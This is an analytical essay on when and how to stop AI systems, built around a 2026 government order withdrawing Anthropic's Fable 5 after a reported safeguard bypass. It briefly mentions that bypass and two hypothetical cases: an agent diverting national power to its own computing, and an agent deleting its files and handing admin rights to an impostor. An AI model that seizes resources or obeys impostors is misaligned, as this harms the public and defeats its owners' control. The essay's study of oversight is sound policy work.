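Suppose an operator fears that a system is about to cause a disaster. Let p be the probability that it will, L the loss that a successful stop would avoid, q the chance that the stop works, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when p × q × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C / (q × L).

The earlier rule for halting the purchasing agent included the harm from stopping only if the alarm was false. Here that harm, C, also applies when the alarm is correct, because a hospital that depends on the system still loses it.

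Suppose stopping costs $50 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion. If the stop is certain to work, the operator should act once p, the probability of disaster, exceeds 0.5%. If it works only half the time, the threshold rises to 1%. An operator who follows this rule will stop systems that would probably have done no harm. At a probability of exactly 0.5%, 199 out of 200 stops will have been needless, and the operator will have to defend them to angry customers.

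Waiting for better evidence can also make the stop less useful. If copies spread while the operator waits and q falls from 100% to 25%, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 2%. Nitzberg told Hall that people might have to decide before they have all the information.

### Who pays for a stop and who pays for waiting

The person deciding whether to stop an AI system rarely bears both the full cost of stopping it (C) and the full loss from a disaster (L). A firm that shuts down its own model loses revenue at once, while most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people, so the firm may wait too long. An official may stop a system too readily if the public would blame them for a disaster but not for customers' losses from the shutdown.

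| Who decides (illustrative) | Cost they count | Loss they count | Threshold if the stop is certain to work | Threshold if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who counts everything | $50 million | $10 billion | 0.5% | 1% |
| A firm that would bear 5% of the loss | $50 million | $500 million | 10% | 20% |
| An official who counts a tenth of the cost | $5 million | $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.1% |

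If p starts at 0.5% and doubles every hour, the firm will stop more than four hours later than society would want. Making firms liable for more of the damage would lower the value of p at which they stop. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, "the incentives are just not aligned" to use it because of the competitive and operational costs.

A firm may also stop a system too soon if it ignores the losses that a shutdown causes its customers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm is ignoring other people's losses or honestly thinks the danger is tiny. That was much of the difficulty in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about Claude Fable 5.

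### The June 2026 withdrawal

The dispute began with a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies.

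| Date in 2026 (US Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Jassy spoke to White House officials and Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrived |
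| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models were offline |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington ended without agreement |
| 26 June | The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

The two sides disagree about how much notice Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company's source says the 1 p.m. call gave no details beyond a "national security threat". An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Digital Today, citing Politico, adds that officials had waited about an hour and a quarter for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take their call.

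The 90-minute deadline passed almost three hours before the letter arrived, so it was part of an earlier demand, not the legal order, which took effect immediately. Anthropic therefore had at least four hours' warning that the government wanted the models down, but no time to prepare for the specific restriction the order imposed.

That restriction covered foreign nationals everywhere, including in the United States, because American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

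### What each side argued

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, a good enough bypass could have given the public the hacking skills that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and imposed controls only after the company refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

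Anthropic thought the evidence was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and says the flaws it found were minor, already known and within the ability of other public models to find. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would halt, because no developer can yet prevent every bypass. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

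Some critics of the order took a middle position. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that there had been no real bypass, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway and that the White House needs an emergency power of this kind. A voluntary pause of a day or two for testing would have disrupted customers less than the 18 days of access they eventually lost.

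Anthropic's later tests support its view of the danger. They found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost nothing that this technique made possible, and q was close to zero. With the illustrative costs above, no probability justifies a stop once q falls below 0.5%. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* also argued that the shutdown had not improved safety.

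However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only one technique. On 12 June, officials also had to consider bypasses that nobody had yet reported. That uncertainty could have justified a short pause, but it is a poor argument for restricting people by nationality. An American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign criminal. The order also cut off foreign engineers at Anthropic, and Rozenshtein points out that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

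The mismatch came from using export controls. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent by blocking* explains that these controls developed around transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas anyone can use a hosted model at any time. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible but doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export.

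### Bringing a stopped system back

Nobody had published a test that Fable 5 had to pass before it could return. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. If the government had held to that condition, a temporary stop would have become permanent. It eventually accepted Anthropic's improved but imperfect classifier after Commerce Department researchers tested the old and new safeguards.

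Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access to it first. This order makes sense if the concern was who would use the model, because officials could approve a short list of known organisations but not hundreds of millions of people.

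Aviation has a more established way of resuming operations after a stop. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned flights by the Boeing 737 MAX but let aircraft already in the air land. It lifted the ban 20 months later, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The fleet's return depended on proof that the danger had gone. Perez notes that the order set no return date and did not require the accident investigation to finish first.

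For AI, Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify them, and expire after a short time unless the authority shows a fresh need. If the June order had expired every seven days, the government would have had to justify it again on 19 June and 26 June. The second renewal would have been hard to defend if the tests by then showed that weaker models could do the same thing.

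A shared measure of severity could help with both stopping and restarting. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic says the proposal would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two and high on the others, since it needed little more than a request to fix some code, so its overall rating would depend on how the scores are combined. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would apply to, which is a good reason for the government to have its own evaluators.

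### A button that nobody pressed

People argued for weeks about whether the June stop was necessary, but the need for one was not in doubt when Steven McCluskey was trapped on the escalator near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. Perez recounts that two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before somebody called the emergency services after roughly 18 minutes.

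The threshold cannot explain this. Stopping the escalator would only have made a few people walk a short way down the steps, and the man was visibly in trouble. The riders may not have noticed the button, or may have thought that only staff could use it. Whatever the reason, giving everyone a stop button that caused little disruption was not enough to make anyone act.

Training doesn't guarantee that people will act either. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff heard alarms but attributed them to a familiar condensation problem. The gas release that followed killed four workers. An AI company's on-call staff could make the same mistake with an alarm that is usually harmless.

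After McCluskey's death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the stop buttons. In July, the same escalator trapped another rider, and this time someone pressed the button within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that it was the person ahead and that the rider had only a hand injury. This suggests that people can learn to use a control that others had ignored, though one case cannot prove that the campaign worked, especially since the death had been in the news.

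City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) tells riders to notice where the stop buttons are as they approach an escalator. The equivalent for an AI company would be a drill in which each person on call halts a test system, so that nobody does it for the first time in an emergency. Managers would also have to accept needless stops without blaming anyone, because a sensible threshold for stopping will produce many of them.

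### Hospitals, utilities and other users

Stopping a system can hurt people who depend on it but had nothing to do with the fault. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) describes the June withdrawal as a model disappearing overnight after businesses around the world had built their work on it. For a hospital or a water company, the consequences could be worse than lost business.

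Stopping the system may not restore the service, either. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's electricity and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Stopping the agent would leave the plants idle, and restarting them would take days. The agent is hypothetical, but Israel does depend on desalination, and a bloom of bacteria shut down most of its capacity in September 2026.

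Perez therefore wants the law to require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going when an AI system stops. Hospitals would still have to sort patients by urgency, banks to authorise payments and utilities to supply water. Each sector would set its own minimum. The authority that orders the stop would also need a plan, in case its own staff depend on the system.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 600 referrals a day, and the model is stopped. If a nurse can check one referral a minute for signs of an emergency, the hospital needs ten hours of nursing time a day to find the urgent cases. The routine ones can wait until the model is running again. The hospital also needs nurses who still know how to sort referrals, and copies of the records that it can open without the model.

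*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. The obvious plan is to switch to another company's model, but this could fail if thousands of customers switch in the same hour, or if the other model has the same fault. Rehearsing the switch on an ordinary weekday, with the usual model disconnected, would reveal some of these problems.

Fallback plans also make it easier to stop a dangerous system. If they cut the cost of a shutdown from $50 million to $10 million, the threshold in the example falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. Graduated measures, such as restricting one kind of request, also reduce the cost when the fault is narrow enough.

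### Pranks, impostors and attackers

Anyone who can stop a system can stop it for a bad reason. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Perez also describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's.

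Attackers may want to disable a stop as well as trigger one. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

The usual defence is to require proof of identity and of authority to order the stop. But these checks can also block the person best placed to help. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. He proposes that equipment of this kind have a manual control that anyone can use without a password. That seems right for an oven, where a prank would do little harm. A control that withdraws a model from every customer needs strict checks, and perhaps two people to operate it, because a false stop could do enormous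 harm.

### Stopping a company as punishment

Identity checks cannot prevent misuse by an official who has the authority to order a stop. Before the June order, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*.

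That history made many people suspicious of the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the controls. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed personality clashes, while officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. An official gave Axios a less political explanation, saying that no other model had passed the threshold set by Mythos.

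The evidence does not establish the US government's motive. Amazon's warning was real, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order may have responded to a legitimate security concern or may have been disproportionate, but was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe or other allies. Foreign customers still lost access, so they have reason to keep an alternative ready whatever the government intended.

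A stop power can also influence a company without anyone using it. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk defying the White House. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to dedicate staff to its priorities. Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale. Some of these commitments are sensible safety measures, but a company in that position would also find it hard to refuse unreasonable requests.

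Published criteria that apply to every developer would make favouritism easier to see, and a quick court review could correct it. Amodei had himself called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", days before the letter arrived.

Court review of a stop order has limits. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the American government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban for treating every rig as though it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The Interior Department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that decision because the ruling had covered only the original ban. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the disaster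 itself may also have hurt the industry. Perez uses the case to warn that the harm from a stop can outlast it. For AI, the case also suggests that a court should be able to block a replacement order that rests on the same evidence as the first.
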